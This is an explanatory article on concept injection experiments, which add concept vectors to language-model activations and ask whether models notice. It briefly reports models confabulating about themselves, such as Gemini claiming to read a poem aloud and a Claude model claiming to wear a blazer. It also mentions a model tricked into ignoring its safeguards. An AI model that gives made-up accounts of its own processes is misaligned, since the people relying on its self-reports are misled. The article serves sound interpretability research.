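# Concept injection experiments: testing whether language models notice changes to their own activations

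## What the experiments test and why conversation cannot settle it

A concept injection experiment tests whether a large language model notices a change to its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Researchers take a pattern of numbers that represents a known concept, such as bread or justice, and add it to the activations. They then ask the model whether it notices anything and what the concept is. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, introduced the method in October 2025. Other groups have since used it on open-weight models, whose parameters are public, so outsiders can alter their activations. The experiments investigate whether a model's descriptions of its internal state ever depend on that state.

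In one example from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) told Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, that he studied the internals of neural networks, that he could inject "thoughts" into its "mind", and that he would do so on half of the trials. He then asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. With nothing injected, the model said it detected none. Lindsey then repeated the same prompt while adding a vector for "all caps" to the model's internal activity. He had made the vector by recording that activity on a text in capital letters and subtracting the activity on a control text. The model now said that it noticed what appeared to be an injected thought, which it related to loudness or shouting and called an "overly intense, high-volume concept" (quoted in *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

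Lindsey treats only two parts of that answer as evidence, that the model reported an injection and that it got the concept roughly right. The remark about intensity may be the kind of embellishment the prompt encourages. The timing also matters, because the model reported the injection at the start of its answer, before it had written anything loud or capitalised from which it could have guessed what was going on.

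### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and each token position has its own. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

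Much research on the internals of these models supports the idea that directions in this space of numbers stand for features of the text. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain that the vector's position along a direction reflects how salient the matching feature is at that stage of processing. Researchers can therefore inject a concept by pushing the vector some way along that concept's direction. They must do this early enough for later layers to process the altered vector before the model produces a token. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers who repeated the experiment on Google's open-weight model Gemma3-27B injected at layer 37 of 62, which left two dozen layers.

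Each token has its own column of computation, and attention connects the columns. Within each layer, attention heads compute two further vectors for every token, a key that works like an index entry and a value that holds the information itself. The model stores both in a cache. When it reaches a later token, each head forms a query, compares it with the stored keys, and copies in the values from earlier positions in proportion to how well their keys match. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that in Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, the prediction made at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions), each carrying 128 numbers.

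This matters for introspection because a model answering a question at the end of a conversation can draw on what it computed at earlier positions as well as on the words there. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injects a concept only while the model processes the first exchange, removes the vector, and then asks about the injection, so any trace of it can reach the answer only through the cache. The architecture therefore makes it possible for a report to depend on an earlier state, but whether models' reports do so is an empirical question.

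In pre-training, developers adjust a model's parameters until it predicts well how documents such as books, news articles, code and forum threads continue, which produces a base model. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant by giving it dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjusting it so that the Assistant's replies come closer to what the developers want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the resulting Assistant as roughly a character in a story that the model generates. If this description is right, Claude answers questions about its inner life as such a character plausibly would.

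### Why a model's word about itself proves little

Models learn from text that contains many people's reports of their own thoughts and feelings, so a model can sound introspective whatever happens inside it. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed under the last to have "read the poem aloud several times". Gemini could not read aloud, and this version did not draft privately before answering. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model running a vending machine business that promised to deliver to a customer in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie.

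This is usually called confabulation, meaning a plausible report about oneself that has no basis in the state it describes. Confabulation is easy to recognize in claims about blazers. But if Gemini had written that it hesitated over the second rhyme, nobody could have told from the transcript whether anything inside the model matched that description.

Pre-training also gives reason to expect little introspection, since it trains a model to predict text that others wrote. *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines a thread in which a user begins a sentence with "When I try to examine my visual perception, I". The best continuation depends on what that user would say, not on the model's own activations. Such training gives a model little reason to develop introspection, or to connect the word "I" with itself if it did. This makes introspection less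 likely but doesn't rule it out. The essay grants that a mechanism for spotting odd combinations of concepts might well be useful to a model, but such a mechanism would still be several steps away from representing the model's own processing.

Tests that only ask models about themselves have mostly found little self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how twelve models behave on nine evaluations (for instance, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back) and asked each model to predict its own rates. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions barely correlated with their behaviour (0.04). Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But it was 0.28 when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves, and 0.35 when a model's behaviour was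 predicted from what the other models said about themselves. The models knew something about how AI assistants generally behave, but showed no detectable special knowledge of themselves.

Some evidence suggests that models have some access to information about themselves that their behaviour alone does not contain. In an experiment summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models*, Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on the same behavioural data. Yet the model need not examine its own states to do this. The LessWrong essay compares it to being asked how you would answer if someone asked you whether Lincoln was the 14th president. You would simply consider whether he was, without inspecting your beliefs. Lindsey therefore prefers to call this ability self-modelling, and reserves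 "introspection" for access to the states a model is in.

Such studies compare a model's words with its behaviour and do not examine its activations, so they have no independent record of its internal state.

### Setting the state by hand

Injection supplies that record because the experimenter sets part of the model's internal state first and asks about it afterwards. The experimenter computes a concept vector by subtracting baseline activations from activations on text about the concept, multiplies it by a chosen injection strength, and adds it to the residual stream while the model processes the question. In control trials, the model gets the same prompt without an injection. The experimenter therefore knows the right answer on every trial, to the extent that the vector represents the intended concept, and any systematic difference between the answers on injected and control trials must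 come from the injection.

That last step is weaker than it looks, because an intervention can cause a true report without the report depending on the state it describes. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, a post on the Alignment Forum, names this problem "causal bypassing" and gives some examples. Suppose researchers train a model to seek risks and it then describes itself as risk-seeking. The training may have taught the model to say "I am risk-seeking" separately from the disposition, so that it would still say this if the disposition disappeared. Likewise, a model with a "bread" vector in its activations may say that it is thinking about bread simply because bread vectors make models talk about bread.

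For this reason, the yes-or-no part of Lindsey's question provides stronger evidence than the naming part. An "all caps" vector obviously tends to bring up shouting, but it has no obvious tendency to bring up the idea of an injection, so a correct "yes" is harder to explain by a bypass. According to a later note to the post, even the yes-or-no part might have the same problem.

### Lindsey's four criteria

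Lindsey credits a model with introspective awareness when it describes some aspect of its internal state and the description meets four conditions, which he calls accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation. Each condition excludes a kind of answer that the others can allow.

Accuracy requires the description to be true. Models fail this requirement when they claim knowledge they lack, or when they explain how they did a calculation but used a different mechanism internally.

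A description is grounded only if it depends causally on what it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model's description of itself as "a transformer-based language model" is accurate but not grounded, because the phrase was learned in training and not derived from the model's access to its own architecture.

Internality requires that the internal state influence the model's report from within the model, not through text the model has already written. A model that a user has tricked into ignoring its safeguards may notice this from its own strange replies. A model steered strongly towards one concept may notice after a few sentences that it keeps returning to that concept. Both reports can be accurate and grounded, but any attentive reader of the transcript could have made them.

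Lindsey's last condition requires a metacognitive representation, an internal state that represents another internal state of the same system rather than merely translating it into words. Suppose we ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that drive it to say "love", and it replies that it is thinking about love. The reply is accurate, it depends on the stimulation, and the model has not read it off earlier output. But the model may have begun with "I am thinking about" because answers to such questions usually begin that way, and then produced "love" because the stimulation made that word more likely. In that case, the reply would not meet the condition, because nothing in the model represented something like "a thought about love" before the word came out.

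Lindsey does not claim to show such representations directly, and names this as an important limitation. His evidence is indirect and depends on how the question is asked. The model has to say whether it notices an unexpected thought, and saying the injected word, "love", would not answer that. To answer "yes" after an injection and "no" on control trials, the model has to do some further computation on its own state. What that computation must represent is open to dispute, and Lindsey allows that it may represent only that the thought was unusual in its context. Other work has nonetheless adopted the four criteria as a working standard, including *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026).

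### Two other definitions

Comșa and Shanahan use a weaker definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism through a causal process that links the two. They deliberately leave out immediacy and privileged access, since some philosophers doubt that even people have these and hold that we work out our own minds much as we work out other people's. In their positive example, Gemini sometimes correctly inferred its temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, from the style of its own text. They accept this as a minimal case of introspection, though Lindsey's internality criterion would exclude it.

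Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with a thermometer example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the reading when they wake. The person correctly reports a fever, and the fever caused the report, but nobody would call that introspection. Song and colleagues instead require the process behind the report to be more reliable than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates the underlying idea with hunger, since you know whether you are hungry without watching your own behaviour.

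They also reran the temperature test on four models from OpenAI and Google. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature when asked for a factual one, whatever the true setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than other models were at judging it from the same text. The experiment is good evidence that the causal definition is too broad.

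Lindsey finds the stricter definition more compelling, but whether an injection trial meets it depends on what information the third party may use. Someone who sees only the prompt cannot tell an injected trial from a control, so a model that reliably and immediately tells them apart has an advantage. Someone who can read the activations could build a detector, and the comparison would then depend on how much compute the detector needs. Neither definition requires a metacognitive representation. A reliable, low-compute shortcut from a state to the right word could satisfy both and still be another instance of the "love" case.

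### The four experiments

Lindsey's paper contains four experiments. In the first, which opened this section, he injects a concept and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. The second tests whether models can tell injected thoughts from text. He injects an unrelated concept over the tokens of a sentence and asks the model, in separate runs, to repeat the sentence and to name the word it is thinking about. The third uses a prefill, a word that someone else places in the model's answer as if the model had written it. Lindsey asks whether the model meant to say the word, and checks whether injecting the matching concept at earlier positions changes the reply. In the fourth, he uses an instruction instead of an injection, telling the model to think about a certain word, or not to, while it copies out an unrelated sentence. He measures how strongly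 the model's activations represent the word. This experiment concerns control over internal states more than knowledge of them, and Lindsey grants that a model might succeed at it without any introspective awareness in his sense.

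## How a concept vector is made, injected and scored

Most concept injection experiments follow the procedure in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Each step involves choices that affect the final percentages, and other groups have often chosen differently.

### Making the vector

Lindsey gives the model the request "Tell me about {word}.", with a word such as "bread" in the gap, and records the activation at the last token before the answer begins. By then the model has processed the whole request, so the activation reflects what it is about to discuss. It also reflects much that has nothing to do with bread, such as the format of the dialogue and the fact that somebody has asked for information. To remove this shared part, Lindsey records the same activation for 100 baseline words, among them "desks", "honey" and "justice", and subtracts their mean:

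v = h(concept) − mean h(baseline)

Here h is an activation, and all activations come from the same layer. Lindsey made 50 vectors in this way from randomly chosen words, including "dust", "origami" and "secrecy".

Suppose activations had only three numbers. If the activation for "bread" is (5, 1, 2) and the baseline mean is (3, 1, 1), the concept vector is (2, 0, 1). The middle number is 0 because it is the same in the "bread" activation and the baseline mean. In Gemma3-27B, a concept vector has 5,376 numbers.

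The "all caps" vector came from a contrastive pair, two prompts that differ in one important respect. Such pairs can capture things that no single word names, and they give the vector a definite meaning in both directions. The baseline for the "bread" vector is a mean over many unrelated words, so its reverse has no obvious meaning. But contrastive pairs are hard to standardise, because different models may represent different concepts, at different tokens, when given the same text. Lindsey therefore used the single-word method for his systematic comparisons. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of vector in *Detecting the Disturbance*. For abstract concepts such as betrayal, they subtracted the mean activation on 20 contrasting sentences from the mean on 20 sentences that exemplify the concept. They also averaged over all the tokens of each prompt instead of taking the last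 one.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues paired requests such as "Please talk about cats." with "Please talk about anything." and added different openings for the model's reply. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the paired activations varied most. Using different openings makes the result less dependent on the quirks of one prompt.

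However a concept vector is made, it may carry meanings besides the intended one, which Lindsey lists among the main limitations of his work. Researchers usually check a vector by adding it while the model writes freely. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that their "cat" vector made the model bring up cats unprompted. This shows that the vector carries the concept but doesn't rule out other meanings.

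*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* provides some evidence that concept vectors carry more than the concept they are named after. The direction along which 500 concept vectors varied most was nearly the same as the one that separated the often-detected concepts from the rest. One end of this direction favoured words such as "facts" and "knowledge", and the other favoured words such as "confused" and "ambiguous". A vector labelled with a noun may therefore also carry something like confidence, which could affect whether the model claims to notice it. Lindsey suggests addressing this by repeating the experiments with vectors obtained in several ways.

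### Adding the vector while the model answers

To inject the concept, the experimenter replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with

h + αv

where α is the injection strength. Continuing the invented example, let the model's activation at some token be (1, 4, 0) and the strength be 2. Twice the "bread" vector is (4, 0, 2), so the new activation is (5, 4, 2). Later layers then work from these numbers as if the model had computed them itself.

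The standard prompt, which Lindsey also used in the "all caps" example, has two user messages. In the first, the user explains the experiment, and the experimenter fills in the model's reply, "Ok." In the second, the user announces Trial 1 and asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" The user also asks what the thought is about, if the model detects one.

Injection begins at the line break just before "Trial 1" and continues through every token of the model's answer. The vector therefore changes the model's activations while it processes the question and generates the answer, but not while it processes the explanation of the experiment.

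Even trivial features of this prompt can affect the model's reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* varied the trial number from 1 to 10 to obtain more samples, and found that some numbers outside that range led Gemma3-27B to make systematic false reports. For example, "Trial 30" reliably made it report a thought about apples.

### Choosing a layer and a strength

The best layer and strength for an injection aren't known in advance, so Lindsey tried layers spread evenly through each model, with strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Models usually don't report a weak injection, and a very strong one makes them ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. For each combination of layer and strength, he ran 50 trials with randomly drawn concepts and sampled 100 tokens of each answer. He injected each vector at the layer he had extracted it from, so a layer can do well because it represents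 concepts clearly, because later layers make good use of the injection, or both.

Lindsey compares models at the best layer and strength for each. This is reasonable for finding out what a model can do, but it tends to overstate the success rate. With 50 trials, a rate near 20% has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points, so the best of many combinations probably scores highest partly by luck. To guard against this, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) chose the layer and strength on 50 concepts and then tested 100 others in *Did I See It or Think It?*, their study of models that process images as well as text. Gemma3-27B's success rate was 38% on the first group and 33% on the second. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* also uses separate data for choosing settings and for testing. But it includes only the 300 concepts on which each model did best during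 calibration, so its accuracies may not hold for concepts in general.

### Running the controls

Control trials measure how often the model claims to notice something when nothing was injected. Without them, a high detection rate isn't evidence that the model notices injections, because a model that always says "yes" would have a detection rate of 100%.

With few control trials, a model can produce no false positives in testing and still have a substantial false positive rate. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) ran 30 controls on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and 50 on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with no false positives on either. At the usual 95% confidence level, zero out of 30 is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to nearly 10%. Zero out of 100, the figure Lindsey gives for Anthropic's production models, lowers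 that limit to about 3%. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran 972 controls on Gemma3-27B and counted three false positives, which gives a much more precise estimate of the rate.

Many experiments also include controls that keep an injection but change the vector or the question. Researchers may inject a random vector of the same length, to test whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect. Or they may inject the concept vector while asking an unrelated question whose answer is plainly "no", to test whether the injection makes the model say "yes" to everything.

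### Grading the answers

The models answer in free text, so Lindsey used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to grade the answers. It judges whether an answer is coherent, whether the answer claims to notice an unusual or injected thought, and whether it makes that claim and then correctly identifies the concept. For a trial to count as successful, the answer must be coherent and meet the last criterion. A closely related concept counts as correct.

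The order matters because of Lindsey's internality criterion. If a model denies noticing anything, mentions its usual thoughts about bread, and then corrects itself and reports an injected thought about bread, the judge must fail the answer because the model could have inferred the injection from its own text. An answer that opens with the word "bread" fails for the same reason. The judge must also fail "Yes, I detect a bread" because it suggests that the model detected a loaf rather than a thought.

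The judge's instructions list "I find myself being drawn to the idea of {word}" as an acceptable answer. Such an answer could arise in the same way as the "love" reply, so a score based on these instructions may include some answers that Lindsey's fourth criterion would exclude.

Judges can also make mistakes. Lederman and Mahowald used Claude 3 Haiku and found that it was too lenient when judging whether an answer named the concept correctly, so for one experiment they searched the answers for the concept word instead. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues compared several scoring methods with human labels on 307 answers, using kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Two judge models scored 0.93 and 0.95, and exact matching of the word scored 0.92. A method that accepted whichever concept was closest in meaning to the answer was too lenient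 and scored only 0.65. The results for judge models are encouraging, but the answers were single words in a fixed format, which are easier to grade than Lindsey's free text.

### From grades to rates

In another invented example, a researcher runs 50 injected trials and 50 controls. The model claims to notice an injection on 15 of the injected trials, and on 10 of those it also names the right concept. It never claims to notice an injection on the controls. The researcher then runs 50 more injected trials in which the answer already begins "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about", and the model completes 30 of them correctly. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* defines four rates that can be calculated from these results.

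| Rate | What it measures | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of injected trials on which the model claims to notice an injection, whatever concept it names | 15 of 50 = 30% |
| False positive rate | Share of control trials on which the model claims to notice an injection | 0 of 50 = 0% |
| Introspection rate | Share of injected trials on which the model claims to notice an injection and names the right concept | 10 of 50 = 20% |
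| Forced identification rate | Share of injected trials with the prefilled "yes" on which the model names the right concept | 30 of 50 = 60% |

A high "introspection rate" does not prove that the model introspects. The forced identification rate measures the model's ability to name a concept separately from its willingness to report an injection. In the example, the model can name the concept far more often than it does unprompted, so it sometimes denies an injection when it could have named the concept.

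Some papers combine these rates into one number. Lindsey subtracts the false positive rate from the rate of correct identification, which gives 20 points here. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* often subtracts the false positive rate from the detection rate, which gives 30 points. *Latent Introspection* uses balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on injected and control trials. The same model scores 65% by that measure, though a model that always said "no" would score 50%.

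### Why figures from different papers cannot simply be compared

Papers differ in what they count as a "true positive". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* counts every injected trial on which the model claims to notice something. Lindsey's comparison of models counts only those on which the model also names the concept correctly. The model in the example would have a true positive rate of 30% by the first definition and 20% by the second.

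Strengths are also hard to compare because papers define them differently. Lederman and Mahowald multiply the raw concept vector by the strength, as in the formula above. Hahami and colleagues first scale the vector to a length of 1, as does *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), a study on training small models to introspect. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues set the strength relative to the length of the activation they are altering. For the invented activation (1, 4, 0) and the vector (2, 0, 1), a strength of 2 gives (5, 4, 2) by the first rule, about (2.8, 4, 0.9) by the second and about (8.4, 4, 3.7) by the third.

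This difference appears even between two studies that inject at layer 37 of Gemma3-27B. One reports a strength of 4, which multiplies raw vectors with an average length of 4,664. The other reports a strength of 0.2, which means the added vector is one fifth as long as the activation. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues chose relative scaling because raw vectors in this model grow about twentyfold between layers 21 and 41, so the same raw strength adds a much longer vector in a later layer. They add that injections of equal relative size may still affect the model's output differently.

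Researchers also differ in how they score incoherent answers. Suppose 20 of the 50 injected answers in the example were garbled. The judge in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* counts a garbled answer as a "no", so the detection rate stays at 30%. Lederman and Mahowald leave such answers out, which would raise the rate to 15 of 30, or 50%. Their choice makes sense if garbled answers are not evidence about introspection, but the rate may then describe only a small part of the trials, because they kept strengths at which as few as 5% of the answers at some layer were coherent.

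Experiments can also differ in which parts of the conversation the injection covers. If it continues while the model writes, it keeps pushing the answer towards the concept, which can help the model name it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026) stopped the injection before the answer for all but one of their models, because continuing made the output unintelligible. The table shows how widely the main protocols vary.

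| Work | Tokens that receive the injection | How the researchers score the answer |
|---|---|---|
| *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* | From just before "Trial 1" through the answer | Judge model reads free text |
| Lederman and Mahowald | The same, except in one experiment that stops at the end of the prompt | Judge model; correct, wrong and vague naming counted separately |
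| Singh and colleagues | The last line of the prompt, for most models | The model's choice among stated options |
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | The opening of the model's turn and its answer, but not the question | Fixed fields for what the model sees, whether it noticed a thought, and which |
| *Latent Introspection* | The first exchange only, across layers 21 to 42 at once | Probability of "yes" as the next token |
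| Hahami and colleagues | One sentence in the prompt | Scores for "YES" and "NO" as the next token |
| *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* | One of ten marked tokens | Whether the top-scoring answer names the right position, or "none" on controls |

The last three protocols need no judge because they use the model's logits directly, the scores it gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. This is exact and takes little compute, but "detection" may no longer mean that the model says "yes". Hahami and colleagues count a detection when an injection raises the score of "YES" relative to "NO" above its level without an injection. Llama 3.1 8B normally favoured "NO" by 3.96 points. With the strongest injection at the earliest layer, this gap shrank by 3.19 points on average, so the model still favoured "NO" on average, yet the adjusted accuracy was 97.3%.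 Under Lindsey's scoring, a "NO" on those trials would have counted as a failed detection.

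## Detecting and naming injected concepts in Claude models

In the first experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey asked nine Claude models, from the small Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, the newest of them, whether they noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 said they noticed one and then named the right concept on about 20% of trials, the figure that press reports on concept injection usually quote. Some of the other models also did this, but less often. On 100 control trials, none of the nine claimed to notice anything.

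Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" but is impressed that it exists at all. Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* quotes him as saying that it "emerged without training". In VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists hacked Claude's brain and it noticed*, he describes the experiments as "kind of on hard mode", because they require Claude to do something it never encountered in training. That makes the low success rate less surprising, but the successes are puzzling, since detecting injections would not have helped the models in training. If they do have a detector for injections, it must have developed for some other purpose.

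### What the 20% rests on

Lindsey ran 50 trials at the best layer and strength, so a rate of 20% means about ten successes. That result is compatible with a true rate between about 10% and 34%. Because he picked the best combination, the true rate is more likely to be below 20% than above it.

A model that sometimes says "yes" for no reason is very unlikely to have produced those ten successes. None of the 100 control trials produced a false claim, which rules out false positive rates above about 3%. (At 3%, the chance of 100 clean controls is 0.97^100, or about 5%.) At that rate, a model would make one or two false claims in 50 trials on average, and ten or more in only about two of every million sets of 50 trials. Each claim would also have to name the right concept. Luck would be a poor explanation even if Lindsey had tried a hundred combinations of layer and strength.

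A model whose true rate of false claims was 1%, however, would still make none in 100 controls 37% of the time. A 1% rate hardly affects the experiment, where the model is told in the prompt that half of the trials contain injections, but it would matter a great deal to anyone relying on such reports elsewhere. If one conversation in a thousand contained an injection, a model that caught a fifth of the injections and raised a false alarm in 1% of the other conversations would produce about 50 false alarms for every correct report.

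### Why the first words of the answer matter

In the "all caps" example, the model's answer begins "I notice" after the injection and "I don't" on the control. The model had written only "I" before the answers diverged, so a reader could not yet have told the two trials apart from the transcript. The difference must therefore have come from the activations, which is how the experiment meets Lindsey's internality criterion.

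Injecting "amphitheaters" at a late layer produced an answer that fails this test. The model first denied detecting anything. It then described its mental state as feeling like "my typical amphitheaters", broke off with "wait, that's odd", and reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. By then the word was already in its answer and obviously out of place, so the model could have inferred the injection from its own text.

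The continuing injection pushes the model towards the concept, so the model's ability to name the concept needs less explanation than its statement that it notices one. Lindsey therefore thinks the interesting question is how the model notices that there is an injected concept in the first place. To do that, it must in effect compute whether its activations fit the rest of the context.

An early "I notice" could still be causal bypassing if the vector made those words more likely without the model noticing anything. Lindsey tested a crude version of this possibility by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

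Success also depends on the layer at which the concept is injected. In Opus 4.1, it peaks at one layer about two thirds of the way through the model. In the other Claude models, the peak also tends to fall in the second half, though it is not always as sharp. When Lindsey injected at later layers, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without recognising an injection, or recognised it only after saying the word, as with "amphitheaters". Presumably the few remaining layers can still push the concept into the output but can no longer use the disturbance to determine how the answer begins.

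### Successes, denials and "brain damage"

At a strength of 2, Opus 4.1 gave some direct answers. With "constellations" injected, it reported a sudden awareness of constellations and mentioned Orion and the Big Dipper. Other successes were more tentative. With "secrecy", it suggested "concealment, hiddenness, or privacy" but added that it could not tell whether this was an injection or its own reflection on the task. With "poetry", it proposed "language itself, or perhaps poetry?"

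These answers also contain much that nobody can check. In the "constellations" answer, Opus 4.1 wrote that it was as if someone had "turned on" the concept in its mind. In the "algorithms" answer, it compared the experience to someone turning on a light in a dark room full of tools. Because the model used the same image for two unrelated concepts, the image looks more like a stock way of talking about injected thoughts than a description of either one. In Lindsey's hand-picked examples with contrastive pairs, which include vectors for "shutdown" and "appreciation", the model also claimed emotional reactions to the injection. The experiment cannot show whether anything in the model corresponds to these reactions.

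Most trials fail, and how they fail depends on the injection strength. When the model denies a weak injection, the disturbance may have been too small to notice. Lindsey doubts that this explains every case, because some concepts go undetected at strengths that are sufficient for others. But the strength only multiplies the concept vector, and these vectors vary in length, so two injections at strength 2 can differ in size. Some of the missed concepts may have needed a higher strength.

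Strengths of 2 and 4 produce the most successes. Lindsey calls the rambling and garbled answers at higher strengths "brain damage". The table gives examples of the main failures.

| Injected concept | From the model's answer | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean | "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." | It denies the injection while writing about the concept |
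| Amphitheaters, at a late layer | "wait, that's odd" | It reports the injection only after using the word |
| Dust, at high strength | "There's a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust" | It treats the concept as something it perceives |
| Vegetables, at high strength | "fruits and vegetables are good for me" | It loses its sense of what it is |
| Poetry, at high strength | "I find poetry as a living breath" | It ignores the question |

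The "ocean" answer is the most puzzling of these because the concept clearly reached the output, yet the model denied that anything had been injected. Lindsey counts such answers as failures, but allows that the model may have detected the injection and been kept from reporting it by something else, such as a trained tendency to refuse.

### Which vectors the model notices

Lindsey also compared five categories of concept (famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs). He made 50 vectors for each category and injected them into Opus 4.1 at the best layer with a strength of 2. The model had some success in every category but did best with abstract nouns such as "justice", "betrayal" and "tradition". Lindsey already had the impression that it was best at noticing abstract concepts, especially those with some emotional charge.

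The higher score for abstract nouns may have a more mundane explanation than better access to abstract thoughts. Lindsey used the same strength for every category, so if abstract nouns have longer vectors or need a weaker injection, they would score higher at a strength of 2 and might lose their lead at 4. The judge's rule against answers such as "Yes, I detect a bread" could also lower the scores of concrete nouns, because a model can easily slip into saying that it detects a hat, while detecting justice can hardly mean anything but detecting a thought about justice.

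Injecting vectors that represent no known concept tests whether a model can notice an injection without having to name it. Lindsey first tried random vectors. Opus 4.1 never reported them until they were as long as a concept vector injected at strength 8, four times the strength at which concept vectors already worked well. Even then, it reported an injection on only 9 of 100 trials. If anything, comparing this figure with the 20% for concept vectors favors the random vectors. Because random vectors have no correct name, the model only had to say it noticed something, while the 20% counts only trials on which it also named the concept.

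The model therefore reacts to the direction of a disturbance as well as its size. If only size mattered, a random vector would work as well as a concept vector of the same length.

The meaning of the direction may matter less. When Lindsey reversed the concept vectors, leaving them with no obvious meaning, the model noticed them about as well as the originals at a strength of 4. When asked what the thought was about, it gave answers such as "mirror", "water", "home", "Pennsylvania" and "awareness", with no discernible pattern for either random or reversed vectors. Lindsey suspects the model made these answers up but thinks the detection may still have been genuine.

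Lindsey suggests that the model has a mechanism for detecting anomalies that is sensitive only to certain directions, which would explain how a vector's direction could matter even if its meaning doesn't. A concept vector and its reverse lie on the same line, so a mechanism that checked for unusual activity along that line would respond to both. A random vector would have to be very long to disturb such a mechanism noticeably, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it is nearly at right angles to any direction chosen beforehand. For a model the size of Gemma3-27B, with 5,376 numbers per activation, typically only about 1.4% of a random vector's length lies along that direction (1 divided by the square root of 5,376).

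Lindsey points out that one layer could do a simple version of this with one neuron for each direction it monitors. But such neurons would compare activations with a fixed standard, and what is normal depends on the prompt. For example, activity that represents bread is normal in a conversation about baking. The actual mechanism, if there is one, must account for context.

### Older, helpful-only and base models

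Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models in the experiment and the most successful, which Lindsey takes as a sign that the ability may grow as models improve. The evidence for this is weak. The two models are closely related, so their results amount to little more than one observation. Among the other seven models, success did not correlate strongly with capability. The Claude models also differ in many ways besides capability, which Lindsey lists as a limitation of his work.

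Post-training has some effect on performance. Lindsey tested the production models, which Anthropic had released to the public, as well as "helpful-only" variants. Each variant has the same base model as a production model, but Anthropic had post-trained it to avoid refusals, with less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty. Some older production models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and their helpful-only variants did better. The helpful-only variants of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 named injected concepts significantly more often than they raised false alarms. A production model's low score may therefore reflect reluctance to take part as much as a lack of ability.

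Some other helpful-only models claimed to notice injected thoughts on many control trials. On these trials, the helpful-only Opus 4 most often named "apple" and "elephant", but also an umbrella, a carousel, a vacation and the colour blue. None of these is among the 50 words in Lindsey's main experiment, so a model that defaults to such words will raise its false positive rate without gaining many correct identifications by chance.

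Base models also tended to have high false positive rates, and none scored above zero on Lindsey's net measure (correct identifications minus false positives). He concludes that post-training is key to eliciting the ability.

That conclusion depends partly on the subtraction. Suppose a base model claims to notice something on 30% of control trials, and both makes such a claim and names the right concept on 25% of injected trials. Its score is −5 points. But it could hardly have guessed the right concept on a quarter of the trials, so the injection must be affecting what it reports. The score is negative because the model also says "yes" too often when there is nothing to report. A score of zero or less therefore shows that a base model's "yes" is not a reliable sign of an injection, but it doesn't measure how much the injected concept influences the answer. Lindsey adds that he cannot tell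 whether the differences among the post-trained models come from pre-training, post-training or both.

### Asking in other ways

The standard prompt tells the model in advance what to look for. Lindsey also tried several prompts that give less away.

Two of them ask the model what it is thinking about or what is going on in its mind. When a concept was injected at every token, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 said they were thinking about it significantly more often than the other models did. Lindsey rightly regards this as weaker evidence than the main experiment, since an answer like the one in his "love" example would count as a success.

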